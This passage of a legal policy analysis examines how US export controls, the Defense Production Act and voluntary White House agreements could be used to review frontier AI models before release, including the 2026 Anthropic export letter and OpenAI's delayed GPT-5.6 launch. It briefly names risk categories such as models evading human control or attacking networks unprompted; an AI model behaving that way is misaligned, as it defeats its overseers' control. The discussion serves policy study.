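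Democrats at the hearing complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on frontier model releases but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For the moment, he pointed to President Trump's June 2 executive order, under which developers can voluntarily show a model to the government up to 30 days before release. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't use that process.

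A developer might submit a model for voluntary testing to avoid a letter that could close its business overnight. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a standard way to evaluate frontier models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. Anthropic made a similar complaint on the day of the shutdown. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts.

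### Why the courts have little to review

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, filed in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that a model and its answers were exempt "informational materials" under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The second argument was unlikely to succeed because Lutnick had not relied on that Act. Legion withdrew the case after the restrictions ended, so the court did not decide either argument.

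If Legion had continued, it would have faced an obstacle unrelated to AI. The statute at 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts actions taken under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption frees BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, although BIS often does so. It also removes the ordinary right to challenge the agency's action in court.

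In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company from China's Xinjiang region challenged BIS's decision to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the Act didn't allow the listing. Because of the exemption, it had to show that officials had violated a clear and specific limit on their power, not just that they had made an ordinary mistake in interpreting the statute. The D.C. Circuit thought the company was unlikely to succeed.

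A developer challenging a licence requirement for model access would face the same test. Despite *Loper Bright*, the government might win with a merely arguable reading of the statute. BIS's old advisory opinions would be useful evidence against that reading, but they are not a limit that Congress wrote into the Act. A constitutional claim would avoid the exemption, so a free speech claim is more useful to a developer in an export case than its chances under the First Amendment alone would suggest.

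A developer could also ignore the letter and dispute the government's interpretation if prosecuted. Few executives would do so, because a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

Granting an export licence is a discretionary federal decision, so someone might argue that NEPA requires BIS to study its environmental effects. But the exemption would probably block the usual route for enforcing NEPA in court, so it would be hard to make BIS study the environmental effects of releasing a model abroad even if NEPA clearly required it.

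### Could a licence application include a study?

BIS already requires companies to provide information before it decides on a licence, and Congress has required one kind of impact assessment. The government must consider how a proposed export would affect the American defence industry, and must refuse a licence if the export would do significant harm. The applicant must supply the information needed for that assessment. A study of how the model could help a foreign military, a hacker or someone making a biological weapon would be a natural addition, since guarding against these dangers is central to the Act's purpose.

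Other subjects would fit less well. The Act is about national security and foreign policy, so BIS couldn't easily demand a study of unemployment or the effects of chatbots on children. Loss of control is somewhere in between. A model that might attack American networks without being told to is a security problem, but a developer would ask what the danger had to do with exports. The study could show a connection for some risks, such as copies running on foreign servers that American officials can't shut down. It would be much harder to connect an export licence to a failure inside the developer's own laboratory.

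A study could also compare the developer's alternatives, such as releasing the model everywhere, starting with allied countries, limiting it to vetted organisations or waiting for better safeguards. Lutnick chose a version of the third option on June 26, and the new classifier for Fable was a version of the fourth. Officials and the company evidently discussed such choices, but outsiders couldn't see why they chose these two.

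Individual licences would be impractical for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so BIS would need a general permission with conditions. It already has one for encryption. A company answers a detailed technical questionnaire, waits 30 days, and can then usually sell certain encryption products in most countries without an individual licence. An AI version could require the developer to submit its study and give CAISI access to the model, then allow the release after 30 days unless BIS objected. The fixed period would also make the rule easier to defend as a limited burden on speech.

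The best moment for review would depend on what BIS controlled. If it controlled access by customers, the study could come shortly before release, when the developer had a finished model to test. If it controlled unpublished weights, the duty to review could arise as soon as a foreign researcher needed to work on them. Officials would then see the model before any customer did, possibly by months, but a full review then would stop much of the developer's work. BIS could instead issue a quick licence for named employees, with security conditions, and require the full study before the weights went abroad.

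Current law supports a control on weights much better than a control on customers' access. BIS could copy the January 2025 rule or use its temporary category for items not yet on the control list, where it put the geospatial software in 2020. Mayer Brown suggests using that category for models with worrying capabilities, so that all developers would know which ones concerned the government. A control on customers' access would depend on the disputed theory behind the June letter unless Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

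The biggest difference from NEPA would be secrecy. The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licence applications confidential, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing the information is in the national interest. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and details of how to misuse a model, but it would also prevent independent researchers from correcting a poor study. With no ordinary court review, they couldn't sue over it either. BIS could require a public summary as a condition of the general permission, but the quality of the process would still depend on CAISI having enough skilled staff to notice what a developer had left out.

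An export licence requirement would affect nearly every leading American developer that keeps its weights private, because avoiding it would mean giving up foreign customers and researchers, which would hurt a developer far more than losing a federal contract. But the law doesn't cover a model that only Americans build and use. The June order cut off American users too only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could keep selling at home while BIS considered its study, and better identity checks would reduce how much the wait for a licence delayed release to Americans.

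## The Defense Production Act

Unlike export licensing, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 can reach a company with no foreign customers or employees, even if it owns its computers and wants nothing from the government. Congress passed the act in the first months of the Korean War so that President Truman could get military supplies ahead of civilian buyers. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes it as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention, which presidents of both parties now use to subsidise industries they favour. A president who wanted to review private AI models would probably consider the DPA early.

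The Act lets the president make a company fill a government order first, ration scarce goods, pay for production, collect information and protect competitors who cooperate. Only the power to ration might let officials hold back a model until they had read a study, and it is poorly suited to that purpose.

### Compulsory orders and rationing

Title I of the Act lets the president require a company to accept a federal contract that promotes the national defence, and to perform it before its other work. Suppliers call these contracts "rated orders", and the Pentagon places hundreds of thousands a year, most of them routine. A supplier must put the same rating on its own purchases for the contract, so the priority passes down the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system for most industrial goods.

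An agency could try to use a rated order to buy an evaluation of a developer's next model, with a written report on whether the model could help with cyberattacks or pathogens. The developer's testers would have to finish the evaluation before working for other customers. But BIS's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for a service it doesn't provide. Frontier developers test their own models but don't sell the tests, so they could probably refuse. Even a developer that accepted could release its model on schedule, because a priority rating only affects the order in which customers are served.

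Rated orders would be more useful for the government's own testing. If CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran short of computing power, it could place a rated order with a cloud provider and move ahead of the provider's commercial customers. It would still need a developer's permission to test its model.

Title I also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities. Under BIS's regulations, an allocation order can cap how much of something a company uses for a particular purpose, or require the company to stop using it. An official might therefore try to limit the chips any developer can use for training until it submits a study.

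Presidents did not use this power from the end of the Cold War until April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it to keep masks and gloves in the country. For a limited time, exporters needed FEMA's explicit approval to send certain kinds abroad, which made the DPA a permit system for those few products.

That system made sense because hospitals were short of masks. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to the national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without causing real hardship in that market. Model weights would fail this test, since anyone who has them can copy them almost for free. Advanced chips are a better candidate,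 but the president would have to find that the military couldn't get enough of them, not that a company might train something dangerous on its own. If the Pentagon had plenty of chips, the claim of a shortage would look like a pretext. The developer would also have a good major questions argument, because nobody has used the power to decide which software a company may create.

### The threat against Anthropic

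The Pentagon has once threatened to use the DPA against an AI developer, to change the terms of its access to the developer's model. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to drop its restrictions on military uses of Claude. If it refused, he said he would either compel it under the Act or label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused and Hegseth chose the label, so no court had to decide what a compulsory order for Claude could require.

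Lawyers who discussed the threat, including Rozenshtein, distinguished two possible demands. The Pentagon might want the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold, without the contract terms that limited its use. Or it might want Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks.

The first demand fits Title I fairly well, since the government would be buying an existing product from a company that could supply it. But the Act doesn't say the government can dictate every term of a compulsory contract, and BIS's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that a usage policy is one of those terms. The Pentagon could reply that the exception covers only ordinary commercial matters such as price and payment. BIS could also rewrite the exception.

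The demand for retraining would be harder to defend. In March 2020 President Trump ordered General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never made, but the company was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer. Anthropic, by contrast, had no plans for a Claude without those limits. If a court thought that training a model involves editorial judgment, an order to retrain it would also raise a compelled speech problem.

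Amodei complained that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it. The contradiction would have made a compulsory order look less like a response to a military need and more like a way to win a negotiation, but it doesn't prove that either threat was unlawful.

The episode also matters for the design of a review. If a civilian agency persuaded a developer to postpone a model and the Pentagon then placed a rated order for it, the developer would have to obey the Pentagon. Another section of the Act would protect the developer from liability for damages that resulted. A law creating a review would need to say which instruction prevailed.

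### Paying for a review

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production needed for national defence. It could pay for much of what a review requires, such as secure laboratories, outside evaluators and early access to a model. A contract for any of these could require the contractor to report the results. But nobody has to take the money, which is also the weakness of research grants.

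Before making a purchase or paying a subsidy, the president must normally determine that the product is essential and that American industry won't supply it in time without help. Independent testing of AI models could plausibly meet that standard, because few organisations do it and their main customers are the developers they test. The models themselves probably wouldn't meet it, because private investors are financing them on an enormous scale.

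But the president can waive some of these requirements. President Trump did so in April 2026 to support oil production and refining, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Under current law, spending more than $50 million on a single industrial shortfall generally requires an act of Congress, but the president can waive that requirement too.

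The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, compared with at least $13.1 billion that Congress had provided since fiscal year 2020. The largest items it lists are chemicals, minerals, missiles and munitions. If some of that money went to chip factories or data centres, the government could negotiate for information about the models that would run there. A grant for a building might also require a NEPA review of it if the agency kept enough control over the project.

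The government can also become a shareholder. In 2025 the Pentagon used Title III money to help buy a large stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. A similar investment in an AI developer could come with a contractual right to see its safety tests. A developer with a choice of private investors would have little reason to agree, but one running out of money might accept.

### The reporting duty of 2023

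Section 705 is the government's best legal basis under the DPA for learning about a private model. It lets the president collect information by regulation or subpoena, require reports and records, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's premises or property. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, and the section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

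President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control. A company developing one, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, who held the weights, and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and describe what it had done about the problems they found.

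Until the department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Reaching the main threshold of 10^26 operations would take roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice, each chip completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

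In January 2024 the White House announced that the department was using the Act to compel reports. BIS tested its questions in a pilot survey and then proposed a permanent rule on September 11, 2024. A company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Owners of large clusters would have a similar duty. BIS would then send questions about the topics in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

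The proposal would have given officials information unusually early, since developers would have had to report plans to train a model, before there was anything to release, export or sell. A computing threshold works for this because a developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, and they can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. If the threshold stayed at 10^26 operations for years, officials would miss some dangerous models and receive reports on others that had become ordinary.

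President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. The revocation left section 705 and BIS's general regulations for surveying industry in place. A later administration could therefore ask many of the same questions without a new statute, as long as section 705 hadn't expired.

### Objections to the reporting duty

Trade groups and Republican politicians complained that Biden had used a law meant to increase production to regulate a product. They argued that Congress wanted the president to be able to get more tanks and medicines, while the AI order treated the industry mainly as a hazard.

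BIS answered that a report doesn't restrict anything. It argued that the armed forces and intelligence agencies were going to depend on these models, so officials needed to know whether American companies could supply ones that were safe, reliable and hard to steal. This argument is convincing for questions about the security of the weights, since a stolen model could strengthen an enemy, and for tests of whether the model behaves unpredictably. It is less convincing for a question about whether an ordinary customer could use the model to make a pathogen, because officials would learn little from the answer about the industry's ability to supply the Pentagon.

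The government could still connect that question to the Act, whose definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. That would be easier if Congress passed the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which would expand the definition to emphasise public health events.

Critics also objected that the duty was permanent. Bullock and colleagues noted that BIS had generally used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, while Biden's order required information "on an ongoing basis". Even a one-time survey could be intrusive. In one from 2011, Bloomberg reported, the Commerce Department made telephone companies list the foreign-made equipment in their networks and describe suspicious hardware they had found.

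The section's wording favours the government here. Congress mentioned regulations, reports and record-keeping, none of which suggests that a company need answer only once. Decades of narrower practice would help a developer, especially if a judge thought that permanent supervision of one industry needed clearer authority. BIS could avoid most of the dispute by sending the same questionnaire periodically and explaining each time why it needed the answers.

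Whether the power to inspect property covers testing a model is a harder question. A government lawyer could argue that a model on a company's server is property, so officials may inspect it by running tests. Ball and Frazier doubt that the Act goes that far. Looking at a machine or a ledger reveals something that already exists, but testing a model means giving it thousands of new tasks and recording what it does. A court might accept that as a modern form of inspection. But it might also read the phrase more narrowly, because it comes from a list of ways to check a company's records and facilities. An agency that only wanted the results of the developer's own tests would have a much stronger legal case.

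### A questionnaire step by step

BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organisations to find out what holds back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. An AI survey would go to far fewer companies.

Suppose Congress has kept section 705 in force and, in late 2026, BIS decides to study the models that six American developers expect to release in the first half of 2027. BIS first has to define the inquiry's scope and purpose. It also has to check that no other agency already has adequate data, so if CAISI has tested one of the models, BIS may need to explain why it can't use those results.

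BIS would next have to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally requires an agency to hold two rounds of public comment and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget before putting the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Six companies would fall below that threshold, but the office's regulations presume that a survey of most of an industry meets it. The public could therefore comment on the questions, even though it would never see the companies' answers. BIS could request emergency approval if it couldn't wait the several months that the normal process takes.

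The questionnaire might ask each developer:

- how many computing operations it has used or plans to use, and in which data centres
- who can copy the weights, and what would stop a thief or a dishonest employee
- which dangerous abilities it has tested for, what the results were, and which tests it stopped or left out
- which safeguards it will use at release, and how often testers got past them
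- which release plans it considered, and why it rejected the others.

The last question is an attempt to borrow from NEPA. Section 705 is a much better basis for asking what a company considered than for ordering it to invent and compare new alternatives. If the developer never considered delaying release, it can truthfully answer that it considered only one plan. Similarly, BIS can ask for existing test results, but a developer that hasn't tested whether its model can help with pathogens can write "none". Officials might argue that the power to require reports includes the power to make a company produce new information, but that would be a broader claim of authority than Biden's order needed.

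Suppose BIS sends the questionnaire on February 1 and asks for answers by March 3. One developer's testers have found that an early version of its model gave novices real help with a difficult step in making a pathogen. The company adds a safeguard, decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model on February 20. It answers BIS fully on March 3. Officials therefore learn of the test 11 days after the release, but the company has broken no rule under section 705.

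An earlier deadline would give the government better information but no power over the release. If BIS had received the answer on February 10, it could have asked the developer to wait or warned other agencies not to buy the model. It could also have considered an is-informed letter, because it also runs export licensing. Section 705 restricts publishing confidential answers more clearly than it restricts the government's own use of them. But a company that expected its answers to lead to an export ban would have its lawyers write them, and the answers would probably be less candid.

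Confidentiality would also make the process less useful to anyone else. If the company asks for confidential treatment, officials generally can't publish its answers unless the president determines that keeping them secret would harm national defence. BIS could release a summary of the industry, but with only six companies it would have to be vague to avoid revealing which company had the alarming result.

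### Agreements between competitors

Section 708 lets companies cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. An official must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparedness for it. The government then works out an agreement with the companies under the supervision of the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that the companies couldn't reasonably achieve its purpose with less harm to competition. Companies that follow the agreement can use it as a defence in an antitrust lawsuit.

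FEMA used the power in 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it for munitions, after the war with Iran raised concerns about American stockpiles. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war* quotes an official who wanted companies to discuss "nasty issues in the supply chain". Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the plan had been in development for nine months.

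AI developers could use such protection. If several competitors agreed not to release a model until an outside laboratory had tested it, a customer could accuse them of conspiring to keep better products off the market. Under section 708, they could agree on common tests, share the results and perhaps set a waiting period. The waiting period would be the hardest part to justify because it restricts competition most directly. The attorney general might conclude that shared testing alone is enough.

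Such an agreement could cover risks and alternatives in as much detail as its members wanted, including questions that section 705 can't force them to study. But it would bind only the companies that joined. A developer that stayed out could release its model while its competitors waited, which would give those competitors good reason to leave.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress has always given most of the DPA an expiry date. It let the main powers lapse on September 30, 2025, then restored them on November 12, extending them to January 30, 2026. Before they expired again, the annual defence act extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. On September 2, 2026, President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended them to December 11.

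Congress had not agreed on another extension by early December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes another stopgap funding bill as apparently inevitable and reports that the White House suggested one lasting until March 31. The September law extended the DPA along with government funding, and the next one could do the same, but not automatically. According to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026), Democrats will take control of both chambers on January 3, and a short extension would leave them to finish the negotiations.

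Parts of the Defense Production Act remain in force during a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions with no expiry date: certain limits on the president's powers, protection from liability for companies that obey an order, voluntary agreements under section 708, and the committee that reviews foreign investment. Compulsory orders and Title III payments aren't on the list. During the 2025 lapse, agencies couldn't award new rated contracts, although Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* argues that they could still place orders under some existing contracts.

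It is less clear whether section 705 survives a lapse. It isn't one of the four surviving provisions, but its text lets the president collect information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The government could rely on those words to keep sending questionnaires. A developer would answer that Congress listed the exceptions to the expiry date and left section 705 out. The developer probably has the stronger argument if the inquiry is new, since the extra two years make more sense for checking on orders and payments that the government made before the lapse. A reporting rule that depends on section 705 could therefore become unenforceable because of an unrelated budget dispute.

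H.R. 7688 would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. In July the full House voted to renew the Act through 2031 as part of its annual defence bill, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). But the Senate's version hadn't reached the floor by the end of October, as Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) notes.

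The bill would also make Title I harder to use. The president can currently order priority for contracts that are "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defence. The bill would delete "or appropriate" and require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this requirement as applying to Title I in general, but the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts it in the subsection on controlling the civilian market. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that it limits rationing but not ordinary rated orders, including one for an AI model.

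Rationing would normally have to end after a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days, so a scheme that used chip allocations to enforce model reviews would be temporary. The emergency requirement by itself might not be much of an obstacle, because several national emergencies are usually in force at once. The emergency over foreign cyberattacks could support an order about models that are good at hacking, but could hardly support one about pathogens.

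The changes to Title III would tighten some limits on the government and loosen others. The government couldn't use Title III to buy shares that would bring its total holding in a company to 15 per cent or more, which would rule out buying a controlling stake in a developer. It would also have to send Congress the terms of each investment within ten days. But officials would no longer need an act of Congress for the largest purchases and subsidies, so they could spend more freely on testing laboratories or early access to models.

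## Voluntary agreements made under government pressure

Officials without the legal power to hold back a model can still ask its developer to wait. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 models for 13 days at the White House's request. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department's export letter had led Anthropic to shut down its newest models. OpenAI called its decision voluntary. If that is right, outsiders have very little legal recourse, because the decision was the company's and courts review decisions made by the government.

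### The order of June 2

President Trump set up a voluntary review process in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). An earlier version would have allowed 90 days for each review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), but the one he signed allows 30.

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Officials may therefore see the model well before the public does.

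Because the test concerns only cyber capabilities, the order might never cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at virology. The order doesn't require a written study or a comparison of release plans, and it has no provision for what happens if officials dislike what they find.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. The White House also said in a social media post that it was not conducting AI model oversight, as Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) report in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

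The disclaimer only stops officials from using that section as their authority for a licence. The order separately preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models under export law ten days later without breaching the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the process voluntary in form but points out that it builds "significant institutional architecture" for testing models before release. If Congress gave a later president licensing power, the testers and benchmarks would already be in place.

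### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House said it had finished its framework for testing AI models by the August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4, officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to take part. The White House still hadn't published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

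Most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models (those with private weights) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. One source told her that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mix of officials carries out the review, with no single agency in charge.

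The framework reportedly also limits how a developer's own employees can use the model during the 30 days, keeping it in a high-security environment and logging who uses it. These limits address a gap in reviews tied to release, which miss the months a company may spend using a powerful model internally beforehand. They also make the review more burdensome, because a developer that relies on its newest model to write code would lose more from 30 days without it than from a 30-day delay in sales.

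Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Nolan notes that their developers disagree about whether this helps them. The developers avoid the review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. On safety grounds, excluding open-weight models is as hard to defend as the export rules' exclusion of published models.

Secrecy would be a legal problem if the framework were binding. Federal law generally requires agencies to publish their rules, and an unpublished rule can't be used against people who had no actual notice of its terms. A small developer that wasn't at the August meeting could invoke that protection if officials penalised it for failing a standard it had never seen, although the law makes an exception for classified material. As long as submission is voluntary, the government can argue that the framework imposes no duties and so doesn't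 have to be published.

### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office, both part of the White House, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capabilities.

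On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6, according to the same source.

OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26, but launched it for only about 20 companies. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). In its announcement, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", but said it was complying because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

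The general release followed on July 9, after OpenAI said the government had given it a green light. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

OpenAI fared much better than Anthropic had. It kept serving some customers, and the delay was shorter than the 30 days in the President's order. Suing would have taken far longer than complying. But the public got no study of the model's risks, no explanation of how officials chose the 20 companies, and no way to judge whether the changes made the model safer.

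### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration moved away from prior approval in the autumn, at least in its public agreements. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control:

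- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks that those controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

These commitments cover more of a model's life than the June order does, since they begin during training. They also extend to biological and chemical risks. But the auditor checks whether a company's controls work, and nobody has to study whether a particular model should be released. The reports go to the board, and the commitments don't promise the government a role in deciding how to respond.

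Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it could still pursue a company that advertised audits to customers but never carried them out. That wouldn't stop a company from openly leaving the Accord.

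The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards, which creates an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could provide a defence, but only if the government first made the formal findings that the section requires.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force soon told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan,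 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Michael was more explicit in an interview that month, vowing to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Ferguson also has considerable leverage, because his commission is investigating several leading AI companies while he helps run the body that seeks their cooperation.

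The Accord became somewhat firmer on December 3, when the Force's members met the signatories and set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't add a penalty for breaking it.

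### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration effectively controls the release of frontier models. It says officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. No single step is a licence, but the export letter showed every other developer what might happen if they refused, and OpenAI limited its launch two weeks later. The paper cites the July clearance as evidence that government approval had become normal.

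Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also used the phrase "de facto licensing". So did MacCarthy (2026) in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, though he was mainly describing the export controls.

The timing doesn't prove that fear of an export order made OpenAI comply. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models. OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate, such as avoiding blame if criminals used GPT-5.6 for a large attack soon after launch. But fear of an order could still have contributed. Sources at leading developers had said in May that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

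The handling of GPT-5.6 resembled licensing more closely than the Accord does. Officials decided which customers could use GPT-5.6 and then cleared its general release, which is very close to what a licensing body does. An auditor hired by the developer has no such power. A true licensing requirement would apply to every developer above some threshold, whereas the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI depended on separate negotiations.

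The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict dangerous models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Its main worry is favouritism. For instance, a president could secretly make one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the other party's.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the imbalance between companies' obligations and the government's. Companies have accepted a growing list of duties, but the government has not said which agency judges whether they have kept their commitments, or what counts as a failure. The institute thinks Michael's statement could be an example of "jawboning", in which officials use informal threats to get something they haven't ordered. If the government doesn't disclose the possible penalties,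 a company can't work out what it risks by refusing.

This criticism holds even if every official acts in good faith. A developer planning a launch needs to know how long a review will take and what would cause a model to fail. Publishing the criteria, except any that would help an attacker, would address much of the criticism without turning the review into a licensing process.

The administration's case for voluntary review starts from the June order's claim that burdensome regulation would stifle American innovation. Kupor argues developers should be responsible for testing their own products, and that they can be punished under existing liability laws if they don't. He also says the government won't simply take their word, and suggests officials should be able to check outside auditors' findings. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he warns that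 slowing development at home would not stop other countries from advancing.

Ball and Frazier made a more detailed case in May, noting that the leading developers already let CAISI examine their models. A testing period of two or three weeks could give hospitals, local governments and election officials time to fix weaknesses before hackers got the same model. The director of the federal cybersecurity agency could then draw on an existing fund to help them, and none of these steps requires an official to forbid the release.

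That argument is convincing for a developer that wants to cooperate, and the government can start such a process much sooner than Congress can pass a law. But it doesn't cover what officials should do when a developer with a dangerous model declines review. Judging from Michael's interview, the administration would turn to export controls. Review that depends on that threat is only partly voluntary, and a developer with no foreign business would have less reason to submit to it.

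### Why there may be nothing to review

A plaintiff suing under NEPA over the GPT-5.6 review would need a final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. The request to OpenAI may have failed both tests, because it began a series of talks and OpenAI could have released the model that day without breaking any known law.

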